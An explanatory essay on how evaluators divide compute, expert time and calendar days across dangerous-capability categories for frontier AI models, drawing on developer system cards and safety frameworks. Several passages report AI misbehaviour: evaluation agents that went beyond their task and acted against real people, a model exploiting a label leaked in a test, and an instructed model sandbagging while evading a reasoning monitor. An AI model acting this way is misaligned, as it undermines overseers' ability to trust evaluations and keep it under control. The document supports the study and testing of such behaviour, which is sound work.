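# Allocating a fixed evaluation budget across many dangerous capability categories

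## What is being divided, and what each evaluation decides

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it unaided. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests on the most advanced ("frontier") models before release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for them. It focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model copying itself and running outside its developer's control).

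The lists have grown since. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, names 14 capabilities, 10 behavioural tendencies and 13 features of a model's setting as possible sources of large-scale risk. Not all 37 need their own test, but some cover several subjects. For example, the single entry "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" spans four fields of expertise. An evaluator who takes such a list seriously has dozens of things to check in one model, a few weeks before its release, with perhaps two virologists who must divide their time among all the virology questions.

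A *category* is one kind of dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon. The *threshold* is the level of capability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or decide differently about release. In biology, this might be the ability to coach a person with no laboratory training through growing a known dangerous virus. A *crossing* means that the model is at or above the threshold, whether or not any test shows it. *Severity* is the expected loss if the evaluator misses a crossing and the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needs.

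The threshold in this example has to specify a person as well as a task, because the same model can enable a state laboratory to cause harm while leaving a novice far short, or the reverse, depending on what each already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the actor's expertise, money and materials to a ladder, to which the model may add rungs. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, regardless of its severity. A nuclear weapon is about as severe as outcomes get, but a model cannot give an ordinary user centrifuges or fissile material. Cyberattacks happen entirely online, so a model may be able to carry out most of an attack by itself. Likelihood and severity therefore need separate estimates in every category.

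### The kinds of test

The test that uses the fewest resources is an automated question set, a list of questions with known answers that a program scores. Once written, it takes some compute and almost no expert time to run. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, estimates that assessments based mostly on such sets take days. However, a score on biology questions is only weakly related to what anyone could do in a laboratory.

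Agent tasks come closer to real work, but running them takes substantial compute and engineering time. The evaluator gives the model tools, a computer environment and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and lets it work through many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process at METR, an independent evaluator. Staff first set up access to the model and tune the software around it on a small set of practice tasks. They then run each task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and several people review the runs that look like cheating.

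In expert red teaming, specialists try to elicit the model's worst behavior and change their approach as they learn. The method's great strength is that they can follow up a suspicious answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow, but this freedom also makes results hard to reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what a red team finds. Red teaming also requires the scarcest experts and yields few data points, because a two-week campaign may count as a single *trial*, meaning one independent attempt.

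The most expensive evaluations are uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 scheduled four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. That comes to more than 22,000 hours of attendance. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so the models under study changed before it ended.

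An uplift trial can cost less when participants work at a computer instead of in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. This does not contradict the laboratory study, which found no significant effect, because the two studies measured performance on different tasks. But an evaluator who had seen only the computer-based study might well have expected a large effect in the laboratory too.

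### Three budgets

Compute, expert hours and calendar days are three separate budgets, and each can substitute for only a little of the others, so pricing every test in money doesn't capture the whole problem. The European Commission's text lists the three separately. It states that evaluation teams should have adequate compute, adequate staff and engineering support, and enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

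METR's account shows why more compute saves little time. Its 1,000 or so runs could in theory finish in about one day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to read the suspicious runs. Doubling the number of machines would shorten only the one day of runs. Wet-lab work is even harder to speed up. One task in the trial by Hong and colleagues asked participants to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer, and more funding would not make the cells grow faster.

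Extra expert hours can make up for a shortage of days only up to a point. A team twice the size can work twice the hours in a week, but it can't speed up much work in which each step depends on the one before. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that with three weeks or less, outside evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that people new to a test environment may spend their first stretch learning their way around it. Three separate two-day windows may therefore allow much less useful work than six consecutive days.

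Evaluators can also lose days unexpectedly. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it had only that week become able to resume most of its evaluation work. An evaluator in that position with a September release date would have been unable to use its compute budget.

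Evaluators can partly substitute one resource for another. They can spend money to rent machines and hire contractors, or have a language model do a first pass over transcripts before an expert reads them. Still, it is useful to measure a test by how much it uses of whichever budget will run out first. If an evaluator has idle machines and two virologists, a thousand more automated cyber runs use almost none of the experts' scarce time, while one more virology test day uses a lot of it.

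### Three things called a base rate

Dividing the budgets sensibly requires some idea of how likely trouble is in each category. The term "base rate" causes confusion here because it can refer to at least three different quantities.

The *prior crossing probability* is how likely the evaluator thinks it is, before testing, that a particular model has crossed the threshold in a particular category. The *event rate* is the share of trials in which the worrying result occurs. Hong and colleagues use "base rates" to mean event rates, specifically the share of participants who succeed. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% did, which left their trial with too little power (too small a chance of detecting a real effect).

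The remaining quantity is how often the harm occurs in the world. Most of the harms at issue are rare, partly because, as Shevlane and colleagues remark, even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. This frequency bears on severity. To get from a measured capability to a risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the capability with the number of people who might misuse the model, how likely they are to try, and how likely they are to succeed outside the test. A long history without engineered pandemics is relevant to all three factors, but it is very weak evidence on whether a new model can coach a novice.

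Confusing the prior probability of a crossing with the event rate is the more serious mistake. Suppose an evaluator can afford 200 expert-graded trials across two categories, cyber and biology, and thinks there is a 5% chance in each that the model has crossed the threshold. A model over the cyber threshold would succeed in about half its attempts. A model over the biology threshold would produce a complete and correct protocol about once in 200 attempts, which still counts as a crossing if a determined user can keep asking and can check the answers. Assume that a model below the threshold never produces the worrying result.

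The planning sheet has one column headed "base rate", with 5% in both rows. A colleague mistakes this for the event rate and gives each category 100 trials, which would miss an event that occurred in 5% of trials less than 1% of the time. This is more than cyber needs, since ten trials would miss a model over the threshold only about once in a thousand times. It is far too few for biology, where a model over the threshold would produce no events in 100 trials about 61% of the time.

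Suppose that both categories come back clean. In biology, the evaluator should lower the probability of a crossing from 5% to about 3%. The colleague, using the wrong rate, would lower it to about 0.03% and rule biology out. Moving 90 of the cyber trials to biology would have barely weakened the cyber evaluation and would have cut the chance of missing a crossing in biology from 61% to 39%, which is still high.

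### What a test is for

The example assumed that the evaluator wanted to rule a capability out. Evaluators also test for other reasons, and the right amount of testing depends heavily on the reason.

Some evaluations aim to *find* a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observes that a model that completes a task has shown it can do that task. The search can therefore stop at the first success. It may take an hour or use the whole budget, but it has no minimum sample size.

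*Ruling out* a capability is much harder, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testing can do it at all. Their main worry is *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show its full ability through tools, prompting, fine-tuning or more compute. In their example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark under the original set-up. After another team built better tools around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt.

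*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. For harms that would show up often, a clean result on a modest-sized benchmark is strong evidence of their absence, stronger than a single reproduced failure would be for the opposite conclusion. For rare catastrophic harms, the current benchmarks among the eight suites Kaur audited fall short by several orders of magnitude.

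These positions are closer than they look, because Kaur's calculation takes as given how often a dangerous model would reveal itself under the test, while Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators often don't know this rate and that poor elicitation can make it far lower than they think. A budget for ruling something out therefore has to cover elicitation as well as trials. Barnett and Thiergart grant that the bar is lower for misuse than for a model acting on its own, because in misuse cases the evaluator only needs to do better than the likely attackers.

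*Comparing* two models usually takes far fewer resources. If a new model scores no higher than an older one that the developer has already judged safe, on both general and risk-specific benchmarks, and nothing else about it suggests greater danger, the European Commission's text allows the developer to treat it as similarly safe. A small set of questions is enough to detect a wide gap in scores, but detecting a narrow one takes many more. If the developer was wrong about the older model's safety, the comparison will carry that mistake over to the new one. Comparison also fails when the models' abilities exceed what the test can reliably measure. METR warns that its measurements are unreliable for models that can handle tasks taking a human expert more than 16 hours, so two models beyond that point may be hard to tell apart.

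The last aim is to *estimate a frequency*, which matters when the loss grows with the number of successes, such as when attackers can run a model thousands of times. A precise estimate takes many samples, especially when the frequency is near zero or one. METR reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but does not report the 99% figure because measuring it well would take many more tasks.

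Knowing that an evaluator ran 200 biology questions is therefore not enough to judge how well it covered biology. That many questions may be plenty to show that a model is weaker than its predecessor, but far too few to rule out an event that happens once in 200 attempts.

### False alarms and false clearances

A test can lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that a model has crossed a threshold (a *false alarm*) or that it has not (a *false clearance*). For any given test, moving the pass mark reduces one error and increases the other. Better access and more time can reduce both, as Charnock and colleagues argue, and this reduction is a large part of what an evaluation budget buys.

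The two errors differ in how much harm they do and in whom they affect. The harm from a false clearance is as severe as the category itself. It falls on the public, may be irreversible, and nobody may notice the mistake until the harm occurs. The harm from a false alarm depends on when it happens. After a *screening test* (a cheap test used to decide whether a category needs a closer look), a false alarm leads only to extra testing. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may prefer to flag too many models at this stage, because missing a harmful capability is worse than extra testing. At the release decision, a false alarm does more harm because it can delay the product or lead to safeguards that turn away legitimate users. The European Commission's text addresses this concern by calling for methods that reduce biological risk without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities.

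An evaluator should not always lean towards alarm, because false alarms draw on the same budgets as everything else. Suppose a screen covers 30 categories, none of which the model has crossed, and wrongly flags one in five. That makes six needless in-depth evaluations on average. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that close study of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. At two weeks each, the six evaluations would occupy a single team for twelve weeks. If the release is four weeks away, the team will rush or drop some of them. If a category with a real crossing is in the same queue, its evaluation could be rushed or dropped too, and the model could be wrongly cleared.

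## How developers and institutes divide evaluation effort now

Developers shorten the queue of evaluations by not running every test on every model. Most of their published rules cover when staff may skip an expensive test or what has to happen before they run one, and few address how many hours each category should get.

### Anthropic's rules for leaving tests out

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of tests and safeguards, with each model it releases. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. They are the same model, released to everyone as Fable, with extra safeguards, and only to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones.

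Anthropic says in the card that it may omit resource-intensive work such as uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

Omitting the trials makes sense if a test is worth running only when its result could change a decision, an idea known as value of information. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, did not advance the capability frontier. Anthropic found it less capable than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research and development (AI R&D), and concluded from this that Sonnet 5 had not crossed the AI R&D threshold.

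The rule about safeguards matters most in the chemical and biological category, where Anthropic has two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether a model has crossed CB-1, so it treats its recent top models as if they had and applies the matching safeguards. Another month of virology tests could settle the CB-1 question without changing what Anthropic does, so the experts can work on CB-2 instead.

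This approach saves expert time but risks a false alarm. If the model has not crossed CB-1, some biologists will face unnecessary refusals. The rule as written covers discussion but not testing, and Anthropic still ran three automated CB-1 tests on Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic did drop tests for AI R&D. Recent models had passed the best human scores on many of its automated tasks, which are now *saturated*, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic did not run these tasks on Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model for research, along with a general capability index and internal measures of how fast its research is moving. This saves compute, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacts many of the internal measures. Anthropic reports less confidence than before that the risk in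 this category is low, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated.

### One category in numbers

Within the chemical and biological category, Anthropic spread its testing of Mythos 5.1 across red teaming, a planning exercise and five automated tests.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry red teaming | 3 experts | Two likened the model to a knowledgeable specialist; one scored its help 0 out of 4 |
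| Biology red teaming | A panel of experts | Median score of 2 out of 4 for help |
| Planning exercise | 5 biologists working with language-model specialists for 16 hours | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |
| Long virology tasks | 2 tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, against a benchmark of 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | One question set | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
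| Evading DNA-order screening | 10 pathogens | Met every criterion for 1; Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all 10 |
| RNA sequence design | 8 attempts, compared with 57 people | Above the 75th percentile of the people |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | 8 attempts in each of 5 set-ups | Above the benchmark |

The model passed Anthropic's benchmark on four of the five automated tests, including both tests for CB-2. Anthropic still concluded, based mostly on people's reports, that the model had not crossed CB-2. The red teamers found that it rarely had new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans until someone challenged it, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision about models this capable.

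Outside reviewers of the card agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the conclusion relied too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts. The chemistry ratings support this objection. Two experts gave favourable ratings and one gave the lowest possible, so the median would have dropped from 3 to 0 if one of the two had also given the lowest rating.

The planning exercise provided no stronger statistical evidence. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, the subject of the exercise, and three had only general microbiologists. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so no ranking of the five teams could have given strong evidence that specialists still had an edge.

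Besides the ratings, Anthropic relied on reports from experts, generalists and a group of its own science fellows, who worked with the model in different formats and described similar weaknesses. That agreement probably deserves more weight than any of the median ratings. But they generally used an earlier version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in this version than in the one it released, and says that this modestly lowers its confidence.

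The reviewers wanted more experts, new automated tests and an independent assessment of Anthropic's unpublished evidence. These require very different resources. The virus-shell test allowed 40 attempts of up to 24 hours each on one graphics processor, or at most 960 processor-hours, and 40 processors could finish them in a day. The planning exercise took 80 hours of biologists' time, plus the time of language-model specialists and graders, and repeating it would require another 80 hours from biologists.

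The RNA comparison made more efficient use of skilled people's time than red teaming does. Its 57 human participants each spent up to two or three hours on the task, or at most about 170 hours in total. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has been collecting their results since 2018, and Anthropic can reuse those results to assess every new model, whereas red teaming requires experts to start again each time. The comparison between humans and the model has to be fair, though, and the reviewers suspected that Anthropic's limit of one million tokens (word fragments) per attempt had held the model back.

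Anthropic enlarged the planning exercise for its next top model, Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Nine people had rated the earlier exercise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the new model's card that describe two scenarios with 16 participants each. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

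Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards in detail, accepts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2. But he complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed the decision, and he doubts that the method will catch a real jump in advance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 clears the model on CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Anthropic had cleared Mythos 5.1 partly because it improved only modestly on Mythos 5. Each comparison is sensible and saves a great deal of expert time. But three modest gains in a row can add up to crossing the threshold, and the comparisons alone would not reveal it. Someone would have to occasionally measure a model's distance from the threshold directly.

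### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google addresses this problem by setting a warning level in advance. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It also has some lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but less extreme risks.

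Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Later versions start with a smaller check, in which staff look at the version's origins, size, input types and general benchmark scores to see whether its capabilities have changed materially. They may also run lightweight forms of Google's *early warning evaluations*, which test for specific threats. A version gets a new full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

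The alert threshold is set below the critical level to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment, so where to put it depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks the critical level, scores rise by 4 points a month, and the next full assessment is three months away. A model could gain 12 points by then, so the alert has to be at 68 or lower. If scores rose by 8 points a month, the evaluator would have to lower the alert to 56 or run full assessments every six weeks. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alerts when progress is too fast for the safety buffer.

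When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with help from internal and external experts as needed, and plans a response. Scarce expert time therefore goes mainly to categories where a less demanding test has already triggered an alert. Google may also update the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. It needs some freedom to do this, because a badly placed threshold would use up expert time on every version. But this also allows a team facing a release date to move the threshold after the model has reached it.

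Google also accepts different kinds of evidence in different categories. For misuse, it assumes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do, and it designs its tests conservatively. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up machine-learning research, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence in that category, as Anthropic does. This evidence takes few extra expert hours because the researchers are producing it anyway.

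### OpenAI's three tracked categories

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes two kinds of evaluation. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests that estimate whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Deep dives* take more effort and check those results through work such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI sets thresholds and safeguards for *tracked categories* of capability, which meet five criteria. It also studies *research categories*, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), which do not yet meet those criteria.

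OpenAI's tracked categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, reports eight current automated tests for biology, six for cybersecurity and five for self-improvement. These counts are a poor guide to effort because some tests are short question sets and others take hours per task.

In biology, four of the tests concern the High threshold, at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative level on three. One of these three is a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, on which the expert level is 80%. Astra passed that level only because OpenAI, to be cautious, counted its 16 refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as having reached High and has applied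 the safeguards, so finding out whether Astra could answer those 16 questions would change little.

The other four biology tests concern the Critical threshold, which includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra stayed below the indicative level on all four. Three of these tests were new, and OpenAI was retiring two older ones. In one of the retired tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from a label left in the test's software. Reading transcripts closely enough to find such a flaw takes staff time that the number of trials doesn't reflect.

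OpenAI prioritizes biology over chemistry because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biology results to judge the whole biological and chemical category. Few developers state explicitly which subject gets more effort and why. Severity is an incomplete reason, though, because a chemical attack might do less damage but be easier for a novice to carry out. A model could also improve at chemistry without improving at virology, and the biology results could miss that change. OpenAI's safeguards cover both subjects, which limits the harm from missing it.

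The cyber evaluation shows how quick tests can lead to more laborious ones. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Some of the automated tests could no longer settle the matter. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

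Experts at OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, and let it work without guidance. It used up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy they supplied lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

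Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An evaluator with only Irregular's results might have placed the model below Critical. OpenAI had both sets of results and concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Because success proves that a capability exists, two well-chosen targets and a few days of machine time gave stronger evidence that Astra had reached Critical than hundreds of easier challenges could have.

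OpenAI tested Astra for self-improvement by asking it to find 41 bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix, and by giving it tasks in writing fast code and training small models. Astra solved 78% of the bugs, and OpenAI placed it below the High threshold for the category.

Sandbagging is the research category that most affects the others, because a model that hides its abilities could pass every other test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the test is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging if it occurred.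 Spending on better detection would make findings of no dangerous capability more believable in every category, but a budget divided only among categories sets nothing aside for it.

### What outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators have less time than developers and less say over what they can examine. METR has reviewed three successive Mythos models under these limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly. It could not establish one without developing more hard tasks.

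METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible. It ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence through scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Reading scores takes far less time than producing them, so METR could cover more in the time it had, but its conclusion was only as reliable as the information Anthropic chose to share. METR was also unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

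In November 2026, METR published observations on Mythos 5.2 that it had written on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D, but was unsure. An early review leaves time to act on worrying findings, but it can't cover changes the developer makes afterwards.

AISI had a similar shortage of time with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that the institute completed four short evaluations of how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but could not finish its tests of the model working as an agent, which were the closest to real use. AISI could therefore say that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but not whether it would do so in practice.

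Better access can make up for some of the lost time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received versions of Astra without the usual refusals and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's safety filters off. Testers with that access don't have to spend time rewording questions that the model won't answer.

### What the EU Code asks for

The Safety & Security Chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must provide adequate compute, staff and time for all four, but the Code does not specify how to divide these resources among them. It suggests 20 business days for evaluation, twice as long as METR had to evaluate Mythos 5.1.

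If each of four risks has its own team, four twenty-day evaluations can all run in the same month instead of taking eighty days. If the cyber and loss-of-control tests depend on the same engineers, they may have to run one after the other, or each will get half the engineers' attention.

Developers treat harmful manipulation more unevenly than any other risk. Google has a critical level for it, while none of OpenAI's three tracked categories covers it. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell in the range associated with one of its thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. More runs of the same test would not have helped, so money for this category would have to go into building a better test.

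### Common ground and differences

All three developers use automated tests to limit expert work, and they use earlier results to decide how much testing to do on a new model. Google and Anthropic both treat a gain in general ability as a sign that dangerous abilities may have grown. This is usually reasonable, but a model with extra training in biology could trail the frontier overall and still lead it in virology. Google's threat-specific tests can catch such a case, but Google says only that it "may" run them at this stage. An evaluator who adopts either rule would benefit from checking separately, for each category, whether a model advances the frontier.

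Anthropic and OpenAI may also treat a threshold as crossed when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it, then add the safeguards and move on. A small evaluator can't do this unless the developer agrees to pay for the safeguards. This approach also shifts part of the testing burden to checking that the safeguards work.

Developers differ most clearly in how much they commit to beforehand. Google plans to set its alert thresholds before a model reaches them. OpenAI publishes an indicative level for many of its tests but bases the final decision on a wider judgement. Anthropic also publishes benchmarks, but its CB-2 decision went against most of them because its experts had found weaknesses that the tests missed. Such judgement can correct for a poor test, but it also makes a budget harder to plan because nobody knows in advance how much expert evidence will be enough.

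The developers also use outside evaluators in different areas. Anthropic's card includes METR's assessment of AI R&D, but no overall conclusion from an independent organisation on chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's card includes outside tests in biology and cybersecurity, but none in its section on self-improvement. Both companies believe capabilities in all of these areas could cause severe harm, so severity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The supply of qualified evaluators and what each company is willing to show them may matter as much.

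Anthropic's account of its chemical and biological tests and OpenAI's account of its tracked categories both omit the staff hours and money spent on each category. The number of participants and the limits on machine time allow rough estimates for single tests, such as the 80 hours of biologists' time above, but they aren't enough to compare the expert time spent on biology with that spent on cybersecurity. An evaluator planning a budget therefore has no published breakdown from these two companies to use as a starting point.

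## Estimating likelihood, severity and cost for each category

Without a published budget to copy, an evaluator has to build one from estimates. These go into a table with one row per category and four columns: the prior probability that the model crosses the capability threshold, the severity of the potential harm, the cost of each test and the decision at stake.

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact together and to spend on reducing them in proportion to the expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites this advice as a reason to estimate both. These two estimates aren't enough to divide a testing budget, because a test of a very serious risk may cost too much, or its result may change nothing.

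The decision column is the quickest to fill in. The evaluator writes down what the developer will do if the model has crossed the threshold, and what it will do if not. If the two entries are the same, as they nearly are for Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, the row needs little testing. The evaluator should also note whether the developer could reverse the decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten its filters or withdraw access later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* stresses that a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't do either.

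### Which categories get a row

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
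4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

The fixed date in the fourth criterion helps an evaluator notice when modest gains from one model to the next have added up.

The second criterion differs from the others because it depends on the state of testing rather than the size of the danger. A capability could threaten thousands of lives and still fail this criterion because nobody has written a decent test for it. OpenAI's research categories include nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to survive and copy itself. Some categories are on that list because OpenAI thinks they need more work before they can be measured rigorously.

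There is a reasonable case for leaving a category off the tracked list when nobody can measure its threshold. Such a threshold can't trigger any safeguards, and OpenAI says it will invest in better threat models and tests for these categories. But an evaluator who budgets only for the tracked list will leave out the money for building the missing tests, and the category may then stay unmeasured for years.

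Measurability is also a matter of degree. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable data and the hands-on knowledge used in laboratories make it hard to quantify how much AI helps in biology, but OpenAI tracks biology anyway. It seems better to use the other four criteria to decide whether a category gets a row, and measurability to decide how to spend that row's money. The money goes to running trials if a good test exists, and to developing one if it doesn't. Until there is a good test, the prior crossing probability keeps a wide range.

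An evaluator may need extra categories for legal reasons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other company rules, but the EU's code requires its signatories to assess harmful manipulation. The criteria may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming.

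### How the lines between categories move the money

If an evaluator divides a budget equally among the EU code's four mandatory risks, cyber offence gets 25%, and so does the joint category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Splitting the joint category into its four subjects makes seven categories. An equal division then gives those four subjects 57% in total and cyber offence 14%, although nothing about the model or the world has changed.

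Developers change the boundaries between categories. In 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category, making AI self-improvement a tracked category and two other parts research categories. It keeps biology and chemistry in one category, so dividing the budget equally among its tracked categories would give the two a single share.

Categories can also overlap. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, including "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A model that helps make a biological weapon could belong under both, so a budget with a row for each would pay for biology evaluations twice.

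If the budget is divided equally among rows, splitting a row in two gives it a larger share. Weighting each row by its expected loss (the prior crossing probability times the severity) mostly avoids this, because the expected losses of the new rows add up to that of the original row if they don't overlap.

Evaluators can organize tests by skill instead of by category. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three "hard steps" that now stop most lone attackers: finding a virus that would spread, planning the operation without getting caught, and doing the laboratory work. Several biological threats share the laboratory step. If an evaluator has separate categories for known and new viruses, one good study of how well a model coaches people through laboratory work informs both, and running it twice would waste the time of scarce virologists. It makes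 sense to list the hard-to-acquire skills that each harm requires, find the ones that recur, and test those first.

If the shared laboratory study underestimates the model's capabilities, the evaluator will wrongly lower the probability in every row that relies on it. Some of the savings from sharing the test should therefore go into checking it.

### Likelihood

The previous model's results are usually the best evidence about a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that Astra has already reached the Critical cyber threshold, so the prior probability that a stronger successor will reach it is close to one, and OpenAI would learn little from spending another month on that question.

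When the last model scored below the threshold, the evaluator needs to know how far below. In the earlier example, the test's threshold is 80 points and scores rise by 4 points a month. The last model scored 60 and the new one arrives three months later, so the trend predicts 72. Past scores have a standard deviation of 8 points around the trend. If these errors follow a bell curve, the new model has about a 16% chance of scoring 80 or more.

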